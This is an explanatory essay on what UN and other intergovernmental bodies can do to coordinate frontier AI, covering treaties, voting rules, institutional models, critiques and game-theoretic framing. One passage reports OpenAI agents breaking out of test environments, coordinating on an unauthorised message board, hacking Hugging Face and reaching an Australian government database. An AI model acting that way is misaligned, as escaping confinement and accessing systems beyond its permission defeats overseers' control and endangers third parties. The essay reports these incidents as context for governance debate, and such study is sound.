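# What intergovernmental institutions can and cannot do to coordinate advanced AI development

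## Intergovernmental bodies and the AI industry they would coordinate

An intergovernmental body is an organisation or standing forum whose members are states and whose authority comes from those states. The United Nations (UN), with 193 members, is the best known. Many others have narrower work. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for air travel, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

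Since 2023, governments, companies and researchers have proposed that the UN, or a new agency modeled on the IAEA, help coordinate the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Critics doubt that bodies that depend on their members' agreement can keep pace with the technology or reach the companies that build it. Whether they can may well depend on the task, since publishing an assessment of the evidence takes far less power than stopping a company from training a system.

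### How states create a body and give it powers

Intergovernmental bodies depend on state consent, because an international obligation generally binds a state only if that state has accepted it. States usually consent through a treaty. Governments negotiate a text and sign it to signal that they intend to join. Each government then ratifies the treaty under its own constitutional procedure; in the United States, the president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, and each party passes any domestic laws it needs to carry out its obligations.

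The process can stall at any step. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it. The treaty has never entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 listed states, including these two.

An intergovernmental body ordinarily has no direct power over an AI company. It can bind a state that has agreed to be bound, and the state then imposes the rule on the company through its own laws and regulators. A rule meant for a developer in California therefore needs the consent of the US government, however many other governments support it.

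A body also needs a mandate (a statement of what it may do), a secretariat (its permanent staff) and a budget, and its members can keep it small through any of these. One example is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. The mandate excludes military AI, and the panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange support "within existing resources and mandates", so the panel and the dialogue came with no new money for a secretariat. It encouraged voluntary contributions from states, foundations and the private sector, provided that they are disclosed. The text does not bar AI companies from donating. The Assembly can also decide, at the session that opens in September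 2027, whether the panel and the dialogue will continue.

### Decision rules and binding force

Once a body exists, its decision rule determines how much opposition can stop it from acting. The differences are large.

| Decision rule | Where it applies | Smallest opposition that can block a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | UN General Assembly, ordinary questions | 97 of 193 states, if all vote |
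| Two-thirds majority | UN General Assembly, important questions such as the budget | 65 of 193 states, if all vote |
| Weighted vote | International Monetary Fund, major decisions that need 85% of the votes | Any holder of more than 15% of the votes; the United States alone has about 16% |
| Majority with vetoes | UN Security Council, substantive decisions | Any one of the five permanent members |
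| Consensus | Conference on Disarmament | Any one member |

Under a consensus rule, any one member can block a decision by objecting. The UN General Assembly habitually seeks consensus but does not require it. It adopted the 2025 resolution on AI without a vote, which means no delegation insisted on one. If one had, a majority could still have adopted the resolution.

Most UN General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. The Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. In many institutions, states accept majority voting on recommendations but keep a veto over binding decisions. There are exceptions, such as the General Assembly's power to set, by a two-thirds vote, the amount each member is legally bound to pay toward the UN budget.

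Most international commitments on AI so far are soft law, meaning agreed norms without legal force. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) found that companies and civil society groups now take part in many of the forums that produce these norms, but that states keep the decisive say over agendas, negotiations and implementation. Soft law can still change behaviour. For example, many non-member states adopt the Financial Action Task Force's standards against money laundering because they see an advantage in doing so.

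### Universal bodies and clubs

Universal bodies, such as the UN General Assembly, are open to all states, while clubs admit only selected ones. Clubs include the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, the BRICS group of emerging economies, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, a literature review for the Institute for Law and AI, note that clubs can often set policy sooner because their members already agree on a good deal. A very broad membership may reach agreement slowly, and then only on the lowest common denominator. Excluding states also has drawbacks, and the review highlights the controversy over China, without which a regime could prove fractured and ineffective.

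Bodies with selective membership can differ in legal form. The OECD has a founding treaty and a permanent staff, while the G7 has neither. Some recent arrangements are looser still. The Paris Call for AI Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron promoted in November 2026, was signed by 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Macron wanted market access to depend on accepting its principles.

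In the autumn of 2026, governments were coordinating on AI in several ways at once. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of that September's UN meetings by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, and new UN processes open to all member states.

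### The industry: few developers, two states, a short supply chain

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most of them are in the United States or China, the two main countries developing frontier AI. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to weaponise AI, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He added that power was passing from states to a few companies and individuals, and that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were not adequately equipped for the shift.

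In June 2026, an order from one government to one company cut off users in every country from two AI models, which illustrates this concentration. The US government had directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

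In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long series of actions on their own, broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government health statistics database; an Australian review later found that it had reached no sensitive personal data. Biometric Update points out that these incidents happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. An authority that examined only products on the market would have examined these systems only after the incidents had happened.

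Training and running frontier AI takes compute, the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips. Engineers often measure it by counting single arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). A few companies dominate the supply chain for these chips. Nvidia, a US company, designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines that print their finest features. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observes that this concentration may make large AI projects easier to track. It has already given a few governments leverage. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have used export controls to keep certain AI chips and chip-making equipment from China, without the involvement of any body with universal membership.

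A capability that only a few leading companies can build does not stay scarce for long. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a system that costs $1 billion to train in 2026 would cost $100 million in 2028 and $10 million in 2030. The leading companies may have far more capable systems by then, but many more actors could afford to build what only those companies can build today. An agreement among a few developers and two governments might cover the frontier in 2026 but miss most of the actors with those same capabilities in 2030.

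### From an "IAEA for AI" to the resolution of 2025

The idea of an international panel on AI dates from at least 2018, when France and Canada proposed one modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Calls for an agency with powers of inspection reached a wide public in May 2023. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, by which they meant systems dramatically more capable than human-level general AI. The agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or compute, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find such projects. The three men expected companies to adopt parts of the scheme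 voluntarily at first and individual countries to follow. They wanted weaker systems excluded.

Guterres said the next month that he would favour such an agency, but it would need the consent of states. As he put it in The New Arab's *UN chief Guterres backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*, "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations".

The UN Secretary-General could appoint advisers himself, and in October 2023 he formed the High-level Advisory Body on AI. It published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the following September. One member told Silicon Republic (*UN AI body*) that the group did not yet recommend an international agency with enforcement functions. It proposed lighter institutions, including a global fund and an AI office within the UN Secretariat. Days later, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact,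 in which they decided to establish a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on AI governance. A resolution set the terms for both in August 2025. In two years the discussion had moved from an inspectorate with power over companies to a panel that may not prescribe policy and a dialogue that meets for up to two days a year.

Calls for stronger international regulation of AI have continued. In September 2026 a candidate to succeed Guterres called for AI regulation similar to that for nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). In November Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The US government had already made its reluctance clear in September, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios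 warned at a Security Council briefing on frontier AI that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### Institutional models

The phrase "IAEA for AI" covers several functions, and much of the academic work since 2023 has tried to separate them. Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, grouped eight possible functions into four model institutions. New or existing organisations could fill each role.

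"International Institutions for Advanced AI" proposes a Commission on Frontier AI that would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on opportunities and risks, much as the IPCC does for climate. The IPCC assessment that the paper cites drew on 14,000 scientific papers, but research on the risks of advanced AI was thin in 2023, so the commission would have less evidence to work with. Governments might also try to distort its findings.

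An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and help states apply them. It might also monitor compliance, through methods ranging from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres. To encourage other states to join, members could refuse AI imports from countries the organization has not certified, much as states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that ICAO has not certified. One concern is that standard-setting may be too slow to keep up with the technology.

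The other two models concern access and research. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would acquire or develop advanced systems and distribute them to societies that the market serves poorly. Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries, is one precedent. But a general-purpose system that is useful for a society's development may also be useful for attacks. An AI Safety Project, modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would give leading researchers the compute and model access they need for safety work. However, it might draw them away from the companies where their work has the most effect.

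In a companion article, *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, Ho (2023) warned that AI will not resemble aviation, particle physics or nuclear technology, so the precedents are only a starting point.

Maas and Villalobos collected 49 proposals for new AI institutions and grouped them under seven models. They also stress that states have options other than creating a new institution. States can regulate at home and let the effects spread abroad, apply existing international law to AI, or adapt organisations they already have. The table compares their seven models with the four from Ho and colleagues. The Governance Organization appears twice because it would set standards and might also monitor compliance with them.

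| Model in Maas and Villalobos | Precedents often cited | Counterpart in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | OECD, G20, climate conferences | None |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | ICAO, World Trade Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA, export-control groups | Advanced AI Governance Organization, in its monitoring role |
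| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | None |
| International joint research | CERN, International Space Station | AI Safety Project |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, IAEA nuclear fuel bank | Frontier AI Collaborative |

### Seven tasks

The enforcement model in the review covers inspection, restrictions and the means of making them stick. These come apart in practice, because an inspector may have no power to set a limit or to punish a breach. Joint research and the sharing of its results, on the other hand, often belong to a single project. Divided along these lines, the proposals contain seven tasks:

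- Assessing evidence means gathering and weighing what researchers know about AI's capabilities, risks and effects, so that governments can discuss a common account of them.
- Setting standards means agreeing on technical requirements and test methods that developers and regulators in different countries can use.
- Reporting incidents means passing on information about accidents, misuse and dangerous behaviour quickly enough for other states to respond.
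- Inspecting means checking, on site or by technical means, whether a state or company is doing what it has agreed to do.
- Limiting means adopting binding rules on which AI systems anyone may build or deploy, at what scale and under what conditions.
- Enforcing means imposing costs on states or companies that break those rules, or otherwise bringing them back into compliance.
- Developing or sharing AI jointly means pooling money, compute and researchers to build systems together, or giving states access to systems that others have built.

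## Arguments that universal state-based bodies do not fit AI, and the replies

Critics of a UN role in AI make six main arguments. Some critics want more international cooperation on AI and doubt only that a universal body can provide it. Four of the arguments, about incentives, speed, companies and money, would also count against a treaty among a few governments. Only the arguments about consensus and equal votes are specific to universal membership.

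### The frontier states gain too little

The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (2025), argues that meaningful agreements made before dangerous systems exist are nearly impossible. His argument about incentives runs roughly as follows:

1. An agreement on frontier AI needs both the United States and China.
2. The United States can regulate its own companies through its own laws, so it needs little from other countries on AI.
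3. Checking compliance would mean opening closely guarded models, training processes and chip supplies to outsiders, which neither state wants.
4. Both states would therefore give up more than they gained, and they will not agree.

Chatham House, a London policy institute, made much the same argument in 2026 and added that China cannot accept outside access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Leicht, who says he is no expert on China, makes the narrower prediction that a Chinese-led effort will fail without equally strong US backing, because countries that depend on US chips and models would not risk joining it.

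Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, attribute the difficulty to the lack of any authority above states. Nobody can guarantee that an agreement will hold, so each government must guess the others' intentions. Trust is harder to build when governments see AI as a source of economic and military advantage. Roberts, Hine and colleagues consider these barriers significant but not insurmountable.

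The second premise is the easiest to dispute. US law cannot stop a Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model, so even a government that regulated perfectly at home would want its rival to regulate too. The third premise holds for inspections, but much less for forms of cooperation that reveal less. For example, a government can warn another about an accident without handing over a model.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (1998) also offered an older explanation, in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, of why powerful states create organisations they cannot fully control. They pointed to centralisation and independence. Centralisation means a permanent structure and staff, which saves states from organising every negotiation or joint operation afresh. Independence means the body can act with some autonomy, within limits set by its members, so it can collect information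 that rivals would not trust from each other, hold resources on their behalf or settle their disputes. Abbott and Snidal also observed that states will accept things from an organisation that they would refuse from another state. For example, a government may take economic conditions from the International Monetary Fund that it would reject if the US Treasury proposed them.

This suggests that an independent inspectorate could make verification of AI development more acceptable to states. China would be very unlikely to let US officials into a data centre, but it might admit inspectors whose recruitment and procedures it had helped to decide. Obstacles would remain, because inspectors can leak secrets and both governments may distrust any outsider. Abbott and Snidal explain what states can gain from an organisation, but whether that gain justifies the risk to their secrets depends on what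 the organisation would need to see.

### Did the events of autumn 2026 bear Leicht out?

Leicht's 2025 claim that the US government "doesn't want anyone to do more on anything AI-related" looks weaker after the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI risks and open a channel for reporting incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

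After President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks, a harm that US domestic regulation cannot reach. Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had given details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

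Leicht also predicted that the United States would take little interest in international engagement on AI beyond bilateral deals, and so far he has been right. Hours before the talks with Xi, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*).

China's motives are harder to read. China's state-run Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks. But China had another reason to seek good relations that week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as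 China's best option to contain chip row* said China needed to stop "this spiral of additional export controls". Cooperation on AI may be partly a way to slow those controls.

None of this tests Leicht's claim about the cost of verification, because no measure reported so far would give either country access to the other's models, training runs or data centres. The scope of the military commitment is also unclear. Bessent referred in the same sentence to "any military decisions" and to "major military actions", which would cover far fewer cases. The two governments have shown that they want some things from each other on AI, but not that they would accept inspections to get them.

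### Diplomacy is slower than AI

The argument from speed is that states take years to negotiate and ratify rules while AI changes substantially within months, so a rule will be out of date by the time it takes effect.

History gives the first premise some support. Roberts and colleagues point out that the IAEA, created in 1957, gained substantive powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The UN's AI dialogue came together faster, but it has much less power. It first met in July 2026, 22 months after member states agreed to create it.

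One way to quantify the second premise is to measure how long a task AI can complete. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the task length at which an AI system succeeds about half the time. Suppose this length doubles every four months. Over a two-year rule-making cycle, it would double six times, growing by a factor of 64. If the best systems could complete one-hour tasks when negotiations began, their successors could complete 64-hour tasks, or eight working days, when the rule was ready. A rule that classified systems capable of one-hour tasks as exceptionally powerful might by then cover ordinary office software.

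The result depends heavily on the assumed pace. With a doubling time of seven months, the same two years give a factor of about 11. METR, the research organisation that publishes the measure, cautions in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the 64 hours in the example are well above that limit. A system that can complete tasks 64 times as long is also not necessarily 64 times more dangerous. Over the eleven years between the IAEA's creation and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a four-month doubling time would imply growth by a factor of more than eight billion, which is a good reason not to extend the trend very far.

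More importantly, the calculation is mainly an objection to rules that fix a number, and rules can set procedures instead. A duty to test every new frontier model for specified dangers before release, and to report the results, would still make sense for a system far more capable than any that existed when states wrote the rule. The tests would need updating, but a treaty can let a technical committee do that without a new round of ratification. States would then have to trust the committee with real power, and it would have to work quickly.

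States can also negotiate quickly. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, they took five months to adopt a treaty on notifying each other of nuclear accidents.

Leicht makes a different version of the argument that is harder to answer. He expects governments to reconsider AI each time they realise how much it matters, and to reopen their earlier agreements. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical product legislation, with specialist officials working out the early compromises. As AI became an economic and then a political issue, ministers and heads of government took over. They had little reason to trust compromises that others had made with different priorities, and the act almost failed.

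Procedural rules offer less protection here, because a government that has changed its mind about AI can reopen a procedure as easily as a threshold. The EU did eventually pass its AI Act, but it could do so by majority vote. A treaty that needs ratification by both the United States and China cannot bypass a reluctant government in either country.

### Leicht's case for agreements after a shock

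Leicht concludes that advocates should stop designing comprehensive institutions in advance and prepare for narrow agreements made in response to events. His model is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval arms race continued for years after the First World War despite its cost and good arguments against it. It stopped only when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships.

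He describes several kinds of shock that could align governments' interests in a similar way:

- Attackers use AI for cyberattacks or to develop pathogens, on a scale that threatens states.
- Dangerous systems spread to actors that the major powers all distrust.
- The AI race becomes too expensive for the countries leading it.
- Economic disruption causes mass migration that no country can handle at its own border.

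Leicht expects leaders to settle such agreements themselves, in late-night summits with hastily assembled advisers. He recognises that this is dangerous, noting that the Treaty of Versailles came out of similar conditions and that its terms helped to destabilise Europe for decades. He therefore wants countries that often mediate, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India, to learn enough about AI to be useful when a crisis comes. He also wants researchers to keep modest proposals ready, written in the language of existing security or labour policy and divided into parts that governments can adopt separately.

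Chatham House likewise thinks that a durable system may emerge only when inaction is clearly worse for governments than coordination. The autumn of 2026 partly fits this pattern. The September agreement came two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Trump announced the joint guardrails while technology outages were causing him political trouble at home. This is the order of events we would expect if Leicht is right, though it does not prove that the incidents caused the agreements.

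In Leicht's view, the best example of a reactive agreement is the 2015 deal that restricted Iran's nuclear programme. It was narrow and had the support of the United States, China and Russia, and Iran mostly complied, although the deal did not last. But the same example supports his critics' best reply. The parties could assign inspections to the IAEA, which already had trained inspectors and decades of experience. If governments wait for a shock before they build any institutions, they may agree on a limit that nobody can check. They may also be unable to recover from the first large shock.

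Building some capacity beforehand is compatible with Leicht's advice, and arguably follows from it. A small technical body that develops inspection methods could be useful long before states agree on anything to inspect. It would also need much less political support than the comprehensive treaty he thinks impossible.

### Companies hold the knowledge and take the decisions

Chatham House argues that, outside China's state-directed laboratories, private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI. These companies also know far more about their systems than governments do, and regulators mostly rely on what developers report or on access they grant voluntarily. An organisation of states can use only its members' knowledge and authority, so it would govern the industry indirectly.

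Ryan Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that an organisation designed to monitor governments and nuclear plants would suit AI badly. A few governments dominate nuclear technology, which depends on physical materials and often on classified knowledge, whereas companies, start-ups and universities develop AI, and many of its inputs are digital and easier to obtain. This argument is more convincing for AI in general than for frontier AI, which only a handful of companies can afford to build.

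The main reply is that only states can compel companies to act. A company can decline to join a voluntary forum, but it cannot lawfully ignore a licence condition, a search warrant or a tax bill. In June 2026, for example, a US order made Anthropic withdraw two models.

Roberts and colleagues see a general incentive problem in bodies led by companies, since companies have the least to gain from strict rules on themselves. Large technology companies, civil society groups and academics founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop guidance for the industry. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, left in 2020 after concluding that the partnership had failed to change its corporate members' attitudes.

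None of this solves the problem of getting information from developers. According to Chatham House, governments often lack the legal authority to make developers disclose how their models work. National legislatures can grant that authority, but an international organisation cannot. Roberts and colleagues argue that an IAEA for AI would be at higher risk of regulatory capture (serving the industry it is supposed to oversee) than the IAEA, because technology companies have strong commercial reasons to influence it. Such a body therefore needs companies to supply information without letting them control its decisions. A universal body short of money may struggle to stay independent, particularly if it can accept donations from the same companies, as the UN's AI panel can.

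### Universal bodies lack money and technical staff

The argument from resources is that overseeing frontier AI takes expensive computers and scarce specialists, and public bodies can afford too little of either. Chatham House compares several budgets:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Forecast capital spending by the largest cloud companies, 2026 | $527 billion |
| EU funding to enforce and implement the AI Act | €1 billion |
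| Initial UK funding for its AI Safety Institute, over two years | £100 million |
| Digital industry's lobbying in Brussels, 2025 | $175 million |

At $527 billion a year, the cloud companies spend about $1.4 billion a day, more than the EU's entire allocation, and spend the UK institute's annual budget in about an hour. The gap has probably widened, because a later count by Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*) put the planned 2026 spending of those four companies alone at $725 billion. The EU and the UK are also richer than most of the organisations in question. The UN has been cutting its spending, and its AI panel and dialogue started with no new money.

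These comparisons exaggerate the problem. Most of the $527 billion goes on buildings, chips and electricity, and a regulator does not need to build a data centre to inspect one, just as a tax authority does not need to be as rich as the companies it audits. The lobbying figure is a fairer comparison, since lobbyists and regulators both spend mainly on people. In 2025 the industry spent more than twice the UK institute's annual budget on lobbying in Brussels.

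States could also raise far more money, so the shortage is largely a sign that member states have not yet decided to pay. A 0.1% levy on $527 billion of capital spending would bring in $527 million a year, roughly eight times what the UK institute received annually. Only governments can impose such a levy, and the US government would have to agree because most of the companies are American.

Staffing is a harder problem, because AI companies can pay more than any public salary scale allows. Borrowing experts from national institutes would help, but few countries have such institutes, and those countries would then do much of the work. How much these problems matter depends on the task. Summarising published research requires a modest secretariat, while testing frontier models independently requires compute, specialists and the developers' cooperation.

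### Consensus yields the least that anyone will accept

When every member must agree, the least willing member sets the terms. Universal bodies have nearly two hundred members with very different interests, so critics expect their agreements to have little substance. Chatham House warns that UN negotiations on AI risk this outcome, and notes that critics have already made the same complaint about the Global Digital Compact. Nabil points to the talks on autonomous weapons, where states have struggled to agree even on a narrow subject.

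Even unanimous agreement may lead to little action. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. When Roberts and colleagues wrote about the recommendation, fewer than a quarter of those members had worked with UNESCO on its tools for carrying it out.

A partial reply is that the General Assembly can vote, but this helps only if the agreement can work without the least willing state. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AI rules are rated from 0 (no rule) to 10 (very strict). Most states would accept a rule as strict as 7, China 5, the United States 2 and one small state only 1. Consensus would produce a 1. A majority could adopt a 7, but the United States would not consent to be bound by it. A club of the United States and China could agree on a 2, slightly stricter than the consensus rule. As long as the United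 States accepts no more than a 2, no voluntary arrangement that includes it can produce a stricter rule, whatever the voting rule or membership.

Clubs also produce vague agreements. Roberts and colleagues give the example of fairness in AI, a principle that every member of the G20 supports. In the EU, this principle has led to bans on facial recognition, while China, in the name of social stability, permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity. Even the G7, whose members have much more in common, has disagreed over which international instruments to develop. A smaller group makes agreement easier only if its members want similar things.

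### Equal votes do not match unequal capability

In the General Assembly each state has one vote, whether or not it builds AI. Countries with no frontier developers could therefore, on their own, pass a resolution that neither the United States nor China supports, but it would change little. Critics infer that the states that can build frontier AI should make the decisions. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that, questions of legitimacy aside, an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. Leicht says that other governments know and care less about AI than the United States and China, the two countries they would want to constrain, and have no leverage over them.

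This argument counts only against equal votes. A body can be open to all states and still weight their votes, as the International Monetary Fund does. Weighting votes by AI capability would suit the frontier states, but capability would be hard to measure, and the weighting might give developers' home governments too much control over rules meant to protect everyone else.

Countries without frontier AI also have a strong claim to take part. Their citizens use the systems, compete with them for work and may be harmed by accidents that begin abroad, as when the OpenAI agent intruded into an Australian government database. Nabil opposes a single global AI agency but still considers inclusiveness the UN's distinctive advantage, because most discussions of AI governance leave out many developing countries. In November 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, whose country belongs to most of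 the relevant clubs, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", Daily Sabah reported.

Legitimacy also has practical effects. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, has opened several of its conventions to countries elsewhere. According to Roberts and colleagues, some of those countries have refused to ratify conventions they had no part in drafting and have pressed for a UN process instead. Legitimacy matters more as falling costs bring capable developers to more states, because states are more likely to follow rules they helped write.

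Equal votes for states are not the same as democracy. Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with over 1.4 billion, and some of the governments voting are not accountable to their citizens.

### The alternative: overlapping clubs and networks

Many critics would prefer a collection of smaller institutions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping international arrangements with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the rest. Climate policy works this way, through UN treaties, the IPCC, development banks, groups of large economies, and coalitions of cities and companies.

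The Carnegie Endowment gives three reasons why using several institutions would suit AI. Governments need to make progress on several problems at once, from understanding the technology to controlling its military use, and can give each problem to a different institution. They can choose members to fit the problem, including everyone for some subjects and only a few capable states for others. They can also begin with non-binding commitments instead of waiting for treaties that may take years or never be agreed.

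Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings Institution), go further and call for a "network of networks". They compare it to the internet, where data can take another path if one connection fails. On this view, duplication is an advantage because several institutions can try different approaches and governments can see which ones work. The internet also has no central governing body, and loosely connected organisations have managed its technical standards for decades. Kerry and colleagues concede that the internet's history is also a warning, because engineers had to add security and privacy protections afterwards and the network helped harmful information to spread.

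Supporters of the alternative acknowledge its drawbacks. With nobody in charge of the whole, a problem can fall outside every institution's remit, and it becomes harder to hold any government responsible for it. Clubs also exclude some countries and companies. In 2024, Roberts and colleagues noted that China did not belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments founded in 2020, and that no Chinese company belonged to the Partnership on AI. They saw this as a sign that two separate systems of AI governance were forming.

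Duplication wastes effort and can confuse. Four international organisations were writing technical standards for AI at the same time. Large companies and rich governments can attend every meeting, but civil society groups with small budgets cannot. Kerry and colleagues' defence of duplication works best for tasks where a failed attempt does little harm. When two institutes use different test methods, for example, others can compare the results and adopt the better method. But if two clubs each inspect their own members, a developer outside both goes uninspected, and nobody learns much from that until something goes wrong.

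States and companies can also engage in forum shopping, choosing whichever forum suits them. A government that dislikes one institution's rules can turn to another institution or create a rival. The Carnegie Endowment expects this particularly between strategic adversaries such as the United States and China, and cites cyberspace as a field that disagreement among the major powers has left extremely fragmented.

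A regime complex does not remove the incentive problem either. If the United States and China refuse inspections in a universal body, they can refuse them in a club too. Its advantage is that cooperation can go ahead on other subjects in the meantime. Roberts and colleagues, who favour this approach, draw on climate policy after the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009, when attention moved from a single bargain to action by many governments, cities and companies. They warn that AI may be harder, because it involves more rivalry between states and more disagreement about values.

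They also think that the current collection of AI institutions is too weak and needs common goals set by an authoritative group of experts. They consider a UN body desirable for that role but doubt that states would create an effective one. As a stopgap, they suggest the OECD, preferably working on projects assigned by the more representative G20, since some states might ignore advice from a mainly European organisation.

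## Sorting coordination tasks by the cooperation they require

Several of the arguments against universal bodies hold for some tasks and fail for others. The United States and China could adopt the same test method without trusting each other much, but neither would stop training its best models just because the other had promised to stop too. Four questions help to tell such tasks apart before anyone chooses an institution:

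1. Who must take part? Count only the parties whose absence would spoil the result.
2. Does anyone gain by cheating? A party gains if breaking the agreement while the others keep it pays better than keeping it.
3. Can the others see cheating in time? They must find out early enough to respond before the cheat has what it wanted.
4. Does one party's failure undo the rest? A missing report leaves a gap in a database, whereas a single dangerous model could harm every country.

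If only a few parties matter, an agreement among them may be enough. If nobody gains by cheating, states mainly need a place to meet and agree on a rule. If states can gain by cheating but others would notice quickly, the threat of ending the agreement may keep them compliant. If cheating is both beneficial and easy to hide, the parties need inspections before they can put much trust in each other's promises. If one party's failure would undo the others' efforts, the agreement has to include every capable party, including those that need money or pressure to comply.

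### Agreeing on a rule and holding back

Suppose the United States and China each choose between two methods, A and B, for testing AI models before release. American laboratories already use A and Chinese laboratories use B, so each government prefers its own method. But both gain most from a shared method, because a company can then test a model once for both markets. The table shows the payoffs for each outcome, with the US first. All state payoffs in this section are illustrative.

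| | China uses A | China uses B |
|---|---|---|
| United States uses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| United States uses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If each government expects the other to use method A, neither gains by switching to method B, and neither gains by switching to A if both expect B. This game therefore has two Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices from which no party gains by changing alone. The governments may argue for years over which method to adopt, but once they have settled on one, neither has to police the other.

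Now suppose two states each decide whether to hold back from training a dangerous kind of model. A state that holds back loses 1.5 in advantage but makes both states safer by 1. If both hold back, each gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. If only one holds back, it gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the other gets 1.

| | China holds back | China goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 1 |
| United States goes ahead | 1, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

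Whatever China does, the United States gets 0.5 more by going ahead, and the same is true for China. Both therefore go ahead and get 0, although each would get 0.5 if both held back. This prisoner's dilemma makes mutual restraint hard. A signed promise does not change the payoffs in the table. Changing them requires a penalty for cheating or a credible prospect that if one side stops holding back, the other will too.

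The political scientists Arthur Stein (1982) and Duncan Snidal (1985) used this contrast to argue that states need different institutions for the two problems. The economist Scott Barrett (2016) said in a presentation on climate policy that the international system is very good at coordination and very bad at enforcement.

### Where the seven tasks belong

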